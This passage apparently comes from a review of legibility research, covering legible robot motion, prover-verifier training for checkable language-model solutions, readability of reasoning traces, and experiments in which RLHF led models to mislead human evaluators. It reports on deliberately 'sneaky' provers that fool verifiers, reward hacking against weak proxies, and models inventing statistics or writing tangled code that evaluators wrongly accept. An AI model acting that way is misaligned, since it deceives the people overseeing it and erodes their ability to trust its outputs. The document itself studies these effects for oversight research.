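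A robot can reveal its goal without these inefficient detours by speaking, provided someone is free to listen. In *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026), Persiani and Hellström describe using a similar measure to choose which steps of its plan a robot should announce first. People guessed the goal much sooner this way than when the robot listed the steps in order or in reverse.

### Matching a mistaken expectation

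In *Explicable Policy Search*, Gong and Zhang (2022) trained agents to do what a person expects, which they call explicability. It is close to predictability in that the person already knows the goal, but the person may be wrong about how the world works. On a windy day, a drone's best route may be a long curve, while an observer on the ground who doesn't know about the wind expects a nearly straight one. A zigzag that stays near the straight line is less efficient than the curve but looks more normal to the observer.

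The agent maximises its total reward plus λ times an explicability score. The score is zero if the agent's behaviour matches the person's expectations exactly, and negative otherwise. Since the agent can't observe those expectations, people compare pairs of clips and say which they find more expected. The agent fits a second reward function to their answers. This function combines what the person values with what they believe about the world, so the agent doesn't have to learn the two separately.

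Gong and Zhang first tried this with simulated people in four navigation tasks. In two of them, the person wrongly thought the agent was likely to fall into a nearby pit, and the agent took a wider path around it. In the other two, the person expected the agent to slip on ice and manage well on sand. The agent crossed the ice anyway when sand would have trapped it, but took the sandy road when sand would only slow it down.

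| Task | Return, ordinary learner | Return, explicable learner | Mismatch, ordinary learner | Mismatch, explicable learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pit | 97.5 | 95.5 | 4.9 | 0.7 |
| Second pit | 95.7 | 94.1 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Sand that traps | 94.5 | 96.8 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Sand that slows | 93.3 | 92.4 | 2.5 | 0.2 |

The mismatch columns are reconstructed. Gong and Zhang print explicability scores of around 90 for these learners, although their definition doesn't allow a score above zero. Every printed score, including those for two other methods, equals the return or is slightly below it. They most likely printed the return with the explicability term already added, so the table shows the difference between the printed score and the return.

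If so, the agent gave up one or two points of return in three tasks and came closer to expectations in all four. In the remaining task, the one with the trapping sand, it earned 2.3 points more than a learner that pursued return alone, which means that learner can't have found the best policy. This gap is larger than any of the costs in the other tasks, so some of the apparent cost may be chance variation between training runs.

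A driving test with human participants shows why the agent needs its own reward as well. Of 14 participants, 12 expected a car to brake effectively in sleet. A learner trained only on people's expectations braked and came dangerously close to the car in front, while one trained only on the task reward changed lanes at once. The explicable learner braked and then changed lanes. Eleven new participants rated it 7.6 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.9 for the learner that drove dangerously and 5.0 for the one that changed lanes at once. Eleven people are too few to rank the last two reliably, but there was no sign that they penalised the dangerous driving people expected.

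### When a longer route saves the team time

The benefits of legibility can make up for its drawbacks when someone else needs to know the goal to act. In *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025) paired a leader program that knew which target came next with a follower program that had to infer it from the leader's moves. The follower always used an ordinary optimal policy. The leader either did the same or chose actions that pointed clearly to its target.

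In the first game, the two agents had to collect six pieces of food, and it took both of them to pick up each piece. Faria and colleagues ran about 250 games with each kind of leader on each of seven grid sizes. Teams with a legible leader finished in significantly fewer steps on five of the grids, and about one step sooner on the other two. On the three largest grids, the follower identified each target roughly 8 to 17 steps earlier. A larger grid gives the leader more routes that stay well away from the wrong food.

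The second game had two hunters chasing seven prey that ran away.

| Grid | Steps to catch all prey, optimal leader | Steps, legible leader | Did the follower identify targets sooner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 113 | 90 | Yes |
| 15 × 15 | about 135 | about 135 | Yes |
| 20 × 20 | about 315 | about 315 | No |

On the middle grid, the follower understood sooner but the team was no faster, apparently because the less direct chase took up the time that better coordination saved. Faria and colleagues suggest that a direct leader gives the prey less chance to cluster, and propose that a legible leader switch to the optimal policy when clusters begin to form. They report only the team's total, not how much longer the legible leader's route was, so we can't separate the time lost to the indirect route from the time saved by coordination.

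Too much legibility can hurt even a team whose target stays still. Liu, Pan and colleagues tested their corrected bonus in a maze where a leader guides a follower to one of four exits. With β = 0.01, the average score was 0.89, compared with 0.54 for two agents that learned independently. With β = 0.1, the score fell well below its best, although the follower recognised the exit earlier and more often than with β = 0.01. The independent agents apparently also lacked the follower's goal-recognition system, so the improvement can't all be attributed to legibility. In a fairer comparison, which used a different learning method and varied only whether the bonus was on, the success rate was 20% with the bonus and 15% without it.

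In a team, the follower's better decisions raise the shared reward, which offsets the leader's detour. An overseer who only watches and corrects the agent adds nothing to its reward at the time, so better corrections have to make up for the reward the agent loses by being legible. None of these studies measured corrections, and in the shape-sorting experiment described earlier, legible motion did not detectably improve them.

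### Routes the learner never tries

A legibility bonus during training changes which actions the learner rates best and so takes most often. Suppose the fastest route out of a maze begins with three ambiguous moves, and the bonus has led the learner to rate each of them below a more legible move. If the learner has five possible moves at each step and picks one at random 10% of the time, it makes any particular lower-rated move 2% of the time. It would make all three in a row about once in 125,000 attempts, and might never discover how good the route is.

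This loss is harder to reverse than a deliberate detour. If the learner knows the shortcut and avoids it for the observer's sake, the designer can get it to use the shortcut again by removing the bonus, but a learner that never found the shortcut has to explore more. The bonus might also lead a learner to useful places it would otherwise have missed, so it could either help or hurt exploration.

No study here measures how much a legibility bonus reduces exploration. Liu, Pan and colleagues kept some random moves throughout training and reported scores, goal recognition and training time, but not which routes their agents tried. *The Legibility Methods in Agent Systems* (Li, 2026) reviews common measures, such as task success, path cost, speed of learning and how soon observers recognise the goal, but none of these records the variety of actions tried during training. A direct test would train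 one learner with the bonus and one without, count the different actions each tried in each state, and compare the fastest routes they found.

The nearest evidence concerns predictability. In *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023) penalised agents for behaviour that is hard to forecast from one moment to the next. The penalty covers only randomness in how the world responds to an action, not in the agent's choice of action, so it doesn't directly discourage exploration. The trained agents still moved through a smaller range of positions and angles than ordinary ones in simulated walking tasks, and in two of these tasks the range was tiny. These measurements come from finished policies, so the learners may have tried other movements and rejected them, or may never have tried them.

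The same study shows that predictability doesn't always reduce the total reward. On a simulated motorway, the predictable drivers slowed down and stopped overtaking. They earned less per time step, but their runs lasted longer, so they earned about 21 points a run, compared with 19 for an ordinary learner. At a roundabout, however, one highly predictable driver earned about 18 points, while less predictable ones earned up to 29.

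The order of training probably matters more for exploration than the choice of formula. Persiani and Hellström adjust a finished policy, so their method can't have restricted what the agent tried while learning it. Faria and colleagues also train an optimal policy first and a legible one afterwards. Gong and Zhang train for both aims at once, but their objective includes an entropy bonus that encourages varied actions. Like practising out of sight, learning first and becoming legible later protects exploration, but it doesn't help a trainer who has to judge the learner during training.

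### When the observer thinks differently

All of these methods calculate legibility using a model of the observer. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) points out that a plan has to be legible in the model the observer actually uses, which may differ from the agent's. In the two-exit example, the agent gives up 0.2 of reward because it expects a detour to raise the observer's belief in the correct exit from 50% to 80%. If the observer wrongly thinks a corridor is blocked, the same detour might look like a sign of the other exit and lower that belief to 20%. The agent would then have given up reward and misled the observer, while its own calculation still showed a gain.

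The easiest solution is to assume that the observer thinks like the agent. Liu, Zeng and colleagues gave their observer the policy that the agent had learned without the bonus, and Persiani and Hellström gave theirs the agent's value estimates. Persiani and Hellström accept that the assumption may not hold in general and suggest explaining to the observer how the agent works. It is especially doubtful for a half-trained learner, because the learner's estimates are still wrong and keep changing, and a person watching is unlikely to share its mistakes.

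Using one model both to produce the behaviour and to score it can also make a method look better than it is. No people took part in the tunnel test, and the followers in the team studies were programs. However, Li's review reports that in an earlier study by Faria and colleagues, people playing an online guessing game identified the agent's goal 85% of the time when it acted legibly, compared with 70% when it acted optimally. They also took about 2.5 seconds less on average when it acted legibly.

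Gong and Zhang avoid much of the guesswork by learning a person's expectations from that person's own answers. This takes extra feedback, and they assume that watching the agent doesn't easily change the person's mistaken beliefs. That may be true of a stubborn misconception about braking in sleet, but it is less likely for a trainer who spends hours with a learner and gets to know its habits.

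## What accuracy do language models give up to be checkable?

Legible motion can make a robot's path longer. Similarly, a language model that has to write legible solutions, meaning ones that are easy to check, may solve fewer problems. Kirchner and colleagues first measured this loss, called the legibility tax, and later methods try to avoid it.

### Right answers in unreadable solutions

Kirchner and colleagues took a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family that had learned from human-written mathematics and trained it by reinforcement learning on school maths problems. The reward depended only on whether the final answer matched the known one, so the training did nothing to keep the steps clear. The model's accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer as it began solving each question in several ways. Late in training the text was largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

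The researchers then asked contractors to judge solutions from before this training, after 3,000 steps and after 7,000 steps, with 45 seconds for each. They were slower and less accurate on solutions from later in training. According to OpenAI's summary of the study, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. The decline was steepest on problems the model could not reliably solve, where readers most need to notice mistakes.

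It is less clear how far this applies to newer models. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, reported that DeepSeek's R1 often mixed nonsense phrases and random words into its reasoning before giving a coherent answer. But when *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reran the test with a different hosting company, R1's average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and the share of traces scoring 7 or more fell from 20% to zero. R1 also got more answers right, so the original host had probably set it up badly, and Jose accepted the criticism.

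*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) provides evidence that rewarding final answers does not by itself ensure that another model can follow the reasoning to the same answer, though supervised learning beforehand helps.

### What counts as checkable

Kirchner and colleagues define checkability with two conditions adapted from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier checks the claims of a powerful but untrusted prover. Here the prover, π, is the model that writes solutions, and the verifier, v, is a smaller model that scores them from 0 to 1.

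- **Completeness:** for every problem x, the prover's solution π(x) is correct and v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- **Soundness:** for every problem x and every prover π′ of the same model family, if π′(x) is incorrect then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

Both conditions are needed because a verifier could satisfy completeness by accepting every solution, or soundness by rejecting every solution. Soundness covers only provers from the same family, so a more capable model might still fool the verifier.

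Real models can't meet either condition exactly, so Kirchner and colleagues look for a prover that is usually right and a verifier that usually accepts the prover's correct solutions and resists a limited set of attacks. They prove that if the verifier commits to its strategy first and the provers respond as well as they can, the game's equilibria are exactly the cases in which both conditions hold. The proof assumes a prover can compute any function from problems to solutions. A language model can't, so the theorem motivates the training method but doesn't guarantee it will work.

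### One round of training

The verifier trains first, on correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem, with the goal of scoring the correct ones higher. In the first round, all the solutions come from the initial prover. Later rounds add solutions from earlier provers, including incorrect ones that earlier verifiers scored highly.

The prover, a single model told to be either "helpful" or "sneaky", then trains against the finished verifier. In both roles it should write solutions that the verifier rates as convincing, but the helpful prover's solutions should be correct and the sneaky prover's incorrect. The prover and verifier then return to their starting weights, and only the solutions carry over to the next round.

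The reward that worked best compares a solution's verifier score with the average for its batch. A solution that scores above average gains the difference if its correctness matches the role and loses the difference if it doesn't. A solution that scores at or below average gets −1. The table shows this for four invented solutions.

| Solution | Score relative to average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
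|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | +2.0 | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| B, incorrect | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| C, correct | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| D, incorrect | −1.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Solution C is correct but hard for the verifier to follow. The helpful prover gets the same reward for C as for D, which is wrong, and less than for B, which is wrong but fairly convincing. If the prover can solve a problem only by a method the verifier can't follow, this reward discourages it from using that method. This is probably one reason models lose accuracy when they are trained to be checkable.

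Kirchner and colleagues chose this rule to put convincingness ahead of correctness. They also tried the reverse, giving a helpful prover the verifier's score for any correct solution and a low fixed reward for any incorrect one. Training went worse, and a very small classifier could tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones throughout training. The researchers suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers had developed different styles, which let the verifier recognise the style without learning what makes a solution correct.

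### Sixty per cent instead of eighty

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee put the accuracy of Kirchner's checkable model at 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained on correctness alone. OpenAI says the checkable model achieved half of the possible improvement, which implies the starting model got about 40% right. In return, people judged the final helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as they judged the starting model's.

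Whether checkability is worth the lost accuracy depends on how much it improves the reader's judgement. Suppose a reader misjudges 15% of the checkable model's solutions and 30% of the other model's, with the same error rate for correct and incorrect solutions. Out of 100 problems, the checkable model gets 40 wrong and the other gets 20 wrong, so the reader accepts 6 wrong solutions from each. The reader also accepts 51 correct solutions from the checkable model and 56 from the other. At these rates, halving the reader's error rate doesn't make up for a 20-point loss in accuracy. Checkability would be more worthwhile if the model might be trying to deceive the reader, or if the loss in accuracy were smaller.

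Some of the measured loss in accuracy may come from the training procedure. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect this was because it shared weights with the sneaky prover. The correctness-only model would also have been less accurate and more legible if its training had stopped sooner, but the researchers knew of no principled way to choose when to stop.

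The human evidence is stronger for the helpful prover than for the sneaky one. The main experiment collected 15,983 judgements from 75 contractors, each of whom saw an even balance of correct and incorrect solutions. The finding that people got worse at spotting sneaky mistakes comes from a pilot with 10 contractors. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected their accuracy.

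### How weak should the verifier be?

Checkability training failed when the verifier was either much too weak or as strong as the prover.

| Verifier's pretraining compute, relative to the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, weak prover, poor legibility |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/63 | Training works |
| Equal | Accurate prover, poor legibility, verifier no harder to fool |

With the smallest verifier, the prover learned to write empty phrases about introducing "useful notations", followed by bad arithmetic. A verifier that can't follow the mathematics may reward text that merely sounds mathematical. At the other extreme, Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it. They can't rule out that better training settings would have fixed the problem in either case.

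Among the verifier sizes that worked, larger verifiers resisted attack better. The researchers trained new sneaky provers from scratch to look for weaknesses in the finished verifiers. After the first round, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers with 1/100 of the prover's compute. Some attacks on verifiers with 1/1,000 of the prover's compute kept succeeding until the fifth round.

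### When only convincingness counts

The method requires known correct answers, both to train the verifier and to reward the prover. In many settings nobody has these answers, and how convincing a solution looks may be the only thing available to reward. Kirchner and colleagues tested this case by giving the prover no role and rewarding it only with the verifier's score. The setup resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a model is usually optimised against a learned imitation of human judgement.

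The prover was rewarded for a high score from the verifier, whether or not its solution was correct, and it learned to exploit this proxy. In each round, the researchers kept training until the prover's accuracy fell below 20%, by which point it was mostly writing wrong solutions that scored well. They then used the known answers to label solutions from throughout the round as right or wrong, and added them to the next verifier's training data.

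Later verifiers generally took longer to exploit, and larger ones, up to 1/100 of the prover's compute, needed fewer rounds before they could resist exploitation for a full 8,000 steps. But later verifiers did not consistently resist the other attacks better. In the flawed pilot, people judged the prover's solutions no more accurately in later rounds than in the first, so there is no good evidence that repeatedly patching the verifier made the solutions easier for people to check.

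### Leaving the solver alone

Kirchner and colleagues recognised that they might be overstating how much accuracy a model loses by being legible, because their model had to work out the answer in the same text that the reader would check. They suggested letting one model reason freely and training another to turn the result into a legible justification.

Kim and Lee built a system that separates correctness from checkability. They trained a solver for correctness alone, then froze it and trained a translator to rewrite its solutions. Their definition of checkability makes the same separation, since it requires only that the verifier accept the prover's solution whenever it is correct. Kirchner's version of completeness requires the prover to be right about every problem, so a model can fail it by being bad at maths, however clearly it writes.

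The translator has two roles, like Kirchner's prover. The faithful translator must keep the solver's final answer, and the sneaky translator must argue for a wrong one. Kim and Lee give the sneaky translator the correct answer so that it can avoid giving that answer. They then alternate between training the verifier and the translator, as before.

| System | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
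| Untrained solver | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the older method | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's final answer 99.8% of the time, and the accuracy difference of 0.1 percentage points amounts to a single problem. A large loss of accuracy was unlikely because the translator's job was to copy the solver's answer. The comparison with the older method is less informative. Kirchner's checkable model kept three-quarters of the accuracy of the correctness-only model, but Kim and Lee's version of the checkable model kept only 39%. Their version also had to write its proof without reasoning beforehand, while the translator could read the solver's working. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may be another main cause of the gap.

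The models were also small and old by 2026 standards. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters wrote the solutions, and Qwen2 with 1.5 billion checked them, so the verifier had about a fifth as many parameters as the prover. Kirchner's successful verifiers had at most 1/63 of the prover's compute, although parameters and compute are different measures of size.

The larger gap is that Kim and Lee did not test whether people could judge the translated solutions. They report that the solutions became shorter and more structured, and they print examples. In one problem, people borrowed 42 books from a library yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator works out 42 books for yesterday and 126 for today, then answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator works out the same two numbers but answers 126. The right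 and wrong solutions differ mainly in the last line, so the reader has to do the addition to tell which is right. The translator's first version was long-winded but included the addition.

This is only one example, but it shows that a shorter solution can be harder to check. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) suggests that language models could address this problem by learning to state intermediate claims that a program can evaluate with little compute, much as chip designers add structures that make manufacturing defects easy to detect. Such a program could confirm that 42 + 126 = 168, but only if the translator wrote it down.

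The solver gets 43% of the problems wrong, and the faithful translator has to write up those answers too. When the solver is wrong, an above-average verifier score counts against the translation. But a below-average score brings a flat penalty of −2, and with four attempts per problem, no attempt can score more than about 1.7 above average on Kim and Lee's scale. A convincing write-up of a wrong answer is therefore always penalized less than an unconvincing one. This scoring gives the translator no incentive to make a wrong answer look doubtful, so the verifier and the reader have to catch the error.

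Even a perfect translated proof would show only whether the solver's answer is right, not how the solver reached it. The translator is told to use the solver's reasoning, but its reward depends only on whether the final answers match. If the solver guessed correctly, the translator could supply a valid proof that had nothing to do with the guess. That proof is enough for someone who wants the answer to a maths problem, but an overseer who wants to know how the solver reached its answer still has to read the original reasoning.

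### Which traces can a weaker model use?

That original reasoning, called the chain of thought or trace, can also vary in how useful it is to a less capable reader. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 traces from 12 openly available models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic questions. They gave two small models increasingly long opening parts of a trace and asked them to finish the problem each time. Their measure, transfer utility, is the small models' average accuracy across these lengths.

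Suppose a small model answers correctly 30% of the time after seeing a quarter of one model's traces, 50% after half, 70% after three quarters and 90% after all of them. Its average accuracy is 60%. If another model's traces leave it at 30% until the last quarter, when it reaches 90%, the average is 45%. Both sets of traces bring the small model to the same final accuracy, but the first has a higher average because it helps throughout.

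Roytburg and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, so more accurate models tended to write traces that were less useful to weaker models. They conclude that current training makes traces effective for strong models but opaque to weak ones. This conclusion is complicated by their table, in which a rank of 1 means the most useful trace, the shortest trace or the least backtracking.

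| Model | Accuracy | Transfer utility rank | Length rank | Backtracking rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 2 | 3 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 | 5 |
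| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 9 | 12 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 1 | 1 |

Two of the four most accurate models rank first and third for transfer utility. Across the 12 models in the table, the correlation between accuracy rank and transfer utility rank is about −0.17. Without OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models, it is about +0.27. With so few models, neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The paper's 95% interval, −0.42 to −0.36, is much too narrow to describe uncertainty about models in general. The results show that an accurate model can write traces of little use to weaker ones, but they don't show that more accurate models generally do so.

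Trace length correlates more strongly with transfer utility, at +0.68. Gemma-3-12B's traces averaged 686 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 5,716 for OpenReasoning-32B. A trace that skips steps is quick to read, but a weaker model has to fill in what is missing.

Transfer utility measures whether a trace helps a reader continue the reasoning, not whether it helps the reader catch errors, so Roytburg and colleagues also had weak models judge whether complete traces were right. In mathematics, the weak models' warnings were more often justified when the traces came from a model with higher transfer utility. The correlation was 0.90 for errors the researchers had planted and 0.87 for natural errors, although the correlation for natural errors fell to 0.48 after adjusting for length. On science questions, no positive relationship remained after this adjustment. Judging whether a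 stated chemistry fact is true takes knowledge that the trace can't supply.

### Rewarding traces that others can finish

In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) turned the same idea into a reward. They cut off a model's reasoning at a random point, gave the first part to a smaller model, and rewarded the original model if the smaller one reached the right answer. The smaller model's success counted ten times as much as the original model's own final answer.

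After training for legibility, Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.0% on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 76.2% after training on correctness alone. A second table in the paper gives the latter figure as 76.8%, so the gain may be smaller, but neither comparison shows a loss of accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B did lose accuracy, scoring 45.0% compared with 50.0%. Qwen's accuracy also fell, to 74.0%, when the smaller model that finished its reasoning traces was a Llama model instead of another Qwen.

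In this experiment, the transfer reward made the reasoning more usable and also preserved some of the variety that exploration depends on. Before training, Qwen solved 95.2% of the problems at least once in 64 attempts. This fell to 92.2% after training on correctness alone, but only to 95.0% with the transfer reward. Late in the correctness-only training, the traces also became less useful to the smaller model, although average accuracy held steady.

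Neither Lee and colleagues nor Roytburg and colleagues tested human readers. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, had 100 people rate four kinds of reasoning about questions of timing. Participants rated R1's raw traces the least interpretable and the most mentally demanding, but small models trained on them were the most accurate in three of four cases. Short, correct traces produced by a program were the easiest to understand but among the worst for training. Participants rated how easy the reasoning was to follow and did not have to find mistakes in it, so their ratings are better evidence of how comfortable the traces were to read than of how easily they could be checked.

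### Wrong turns in the text

Traces are tiring to read partly because models explore in them. *JudgeRLVR* (2026) describes how rewards for final answers push models to try out branches, revise steps and correct themselves as they write. Kirchner's correctness-only model similarly solved each question in several ways. Backtracking means abandoning or revising an earlier step, often after a word such as "wait". Unlike exploration during training, it happens within a single answer.

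A reader who finds a wrong step in a trace, like a trainer who sees a robot make an odd move, can't immediately tell whether it is a mistake or an attempt that will soon be dropped. Unlike the robot's movement, a trace often marks a change of course in words, so the reader can go back and discard the abandoned step. But this takes time, and a reader with 45 seconds may judge the solution by a step that the model has already dropped.

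In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026) analysed 6,000 traces on competition mathematics. An isolated correction early in a trace was often compatible with a right answer, while wrong answers more often came with serious reversals that persisted and clustered late. An overseer could treat late clusters as a warning, but the correlation may arise because harder problems cause both the reversals and the errors.

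Backtracking doesn't seem to make traces useless to weaker models. In Roytburg and colleagues' table, the models that backtracked more had slightly higher transfer utility on average, but the rank correlation was about 0.3 and could easily be due to chance. Longer traces have more room for both useful steps and reversals. The backtracking counts are also approximate, because they came from an AI judge that mostly ranked traces in the same order as human annotators but often disagreed with them about the exact number of reversals.

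A translator can remove the wrong turns from a solution while leaving the solver free to explore, much as a robot can practise out of sight and perform only what it has learned. The reader gets a cleaner argument but no longer sees, for example, that the solver discarded six attempts before settling on an answer. Those attempts may not matter for checking a proof, which is valid or invalid however the solver found it, but they are useful evidence for deciding how far to trust the solver on the next problem.

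*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a model that reasons in internal numerical states instead of writing out its steps. The researchers tracked which multiple-choice answer the model favoured at each step. In 32% of cases, it settled on one answer and then switched to another, and it was more accurate when it did. In 72% of the switches, the abandoned answer was the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question, compared with 25% expected by chance. The switches looked much more like correction than random exploration, but an overseer would have had no text showing them.

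## Does training for human approval teach models to look right rather than be right?

When a task has no answer key, developers often reward the output that people approve of, and the model can learn to give wrong answers that look right. Kirchner and colleagues saw this when they rewarded a model only for convincing a verifier, though their verifier was a small model rather than a person. The best-known evidence about people comes from a 2024 experiment in which training made models' mistakes more convincing. Other researchers later examined the experiment's code and found that in one of its two tasks, neither the model nor the program scoring it had the text needed to tell right answers from wrong ones.

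### What approval pays for

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, breaks a judge's approval rate into two parts:

approval = a × (1 − m) + (1 − a) × f

Here a is the share of answers that are right, m is the share of right answers the judge rejects, and f is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts.

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and the judge accepts 70% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The approval rate is then 55%. If the model gets 60% of its answers right instead of 50%, approval rises by 3 points. If it instead makes its wrong answers more convincing, so that the judge accepts 50% of them, approval rises by 5 points. The reward depends only on approval, so training favours whichever change is easier to learn.

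Each extra right answer adds 1 − m − f to approval. This amount measures how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones, and it is zero for a judge who can't tell them apart. With such a judge, being right doesn't increase the model's approval, but being convincing still does.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three rewards: true correctness, which is what developers want; the judgement of people with limited time; and a proxy for that judgement, which is used in training because asking a person about every output would cost too much. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the proxy is usually a reward model.

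Because the model trains only against the proxy, it might learn tricks that score well on the proxy but that any person would spot. An earlier model, for example, wrote barely readable summaries to score well on an automatic measure. Such tricks do little harm because people can reject them. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary RLHF also produces mistakes that people miss.

### Three minutes with a long story

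In the first task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a story or article, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, and wrote an argument for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B against two reward models. One imitated people's evaluations of arguments on this task, and the other imitated the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' replies.

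They then hired 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The evaluators could consult the full text, but reading 5,000 tokens at a normal speed takes about 15 minutes.

The second task was programming. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on test cases of their own. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model, Deepseek-Coder-7B, for passing the two easiest of the roughly 34 tests that came with each problem. This proxy agreed with the evaluators almost as well as the evaluators agreed with one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

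For each task, evaluators judged answers to 250 questions from before and after training, without knowing which were which.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
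| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three cases. On the reading questions, about half of the model's answers were wrong, so a 24-point rise in the acceptance of wrong answers would by itself raise approval by about 12 points, more than the total rise in approval with either reward model. After training with the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than chance.

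The evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the later programs, so laziness does not explain the result. Error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of evaluators in the three cases, so a few gullible people did not produce it either.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness and had people judge their answers to a smaller sample of 160 questions. These models got more answers right, and evaluators' acceptance of their wrong answers rose much less. On the reading questions, the models' arguments were often unconvincing and left evaluators unsure. The same training method with a better reward mostly avoided the effect, which is good evidence that the flawed reward caused it.

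### Invented statistics and tangled code

The model invented evidence both before and after training, but evaluators found the later inventions more convincing. Before training, the evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer. In one example, the trained model wrongly argued that open-access publishing would increase publishers' funds and supported this with invented figures about the economic benefits. The evaluator agreed, citing the statistics. The trained model also argued more consistently for its chosen answer, whereas the untrained model sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other.

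The programs misled people in a different way, by becoming harder to follow. After training for approval, incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators relied on running tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3%, but its clear structure made the mistake easy to find. The less legible code helped the trained model because it pushed evaluators towards a check the code could pass.

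### Stories cut to a tenth of their length

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's December 2025 paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, challenged the claim that this was ordinary RLHF. They had planned to build on the study, but when they reran its code for the reading questions, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They found that the code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average story's length, before giving it to the model. GPT-4o judged that in 86–88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without any of the story.

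The first restriction made it very hard for the model to increase a, its share of right answers in the approval formula. The second left the reward model with little basis for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, so right answers received almost no extra reward. The model could still improve its score by writing more convincing arguments.

Chandna and colleagues then changed the setup for the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, which required replacing Llama 2, which could read only 4,096 tokens, with Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before answering, and marked which of its quotations appeared in the story. Accuracy rose during training from about 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it went from about 52% to 50%. The reward also rose, so higher scores now went with better answers.

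Chandna and colleagues attribute the original result entirely to the missing text, but another of their runs suggests that the change of model or prompts also mattered. In that run, they kept the new model and prompts but cut the stories and hid them from the reward model again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which confirms that the missing text kept the model from learning the task. But accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, so the run did not meet their definition of reward hacking.

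Chandna and colleagues also define reward hacking more strictly than the finding they were testing. Wen and colleagues reported that approval rose while correctness barely changed. A model that became more persuasive while its accuracy stayed the same would fit that finding but not the stricter definition. Only human judges could settle whether the arguments in the new runs were more misleading, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They also did not retrain with the task-specific reward model, though it had the same missing text.

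The programming result has held up better. Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The limit may have encouraged dense code, which would help explain why the programs became harder to read. But the researchers did not retrain the programming model, and said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. The reward in this task was deliberately weak, covering only two easy tests, but the evaluators' own checks were weak in much the same way.

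### Whose view was limited?

Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately made the reward models flawed. They said they withheld the story from the reward model to simulate real supervision, in which people with little time can't check every argument against a long article. They added that many developers with less computing power than the largest companies also cut their inputs. They also said they had not prompted or rewarded the model to deceive people.

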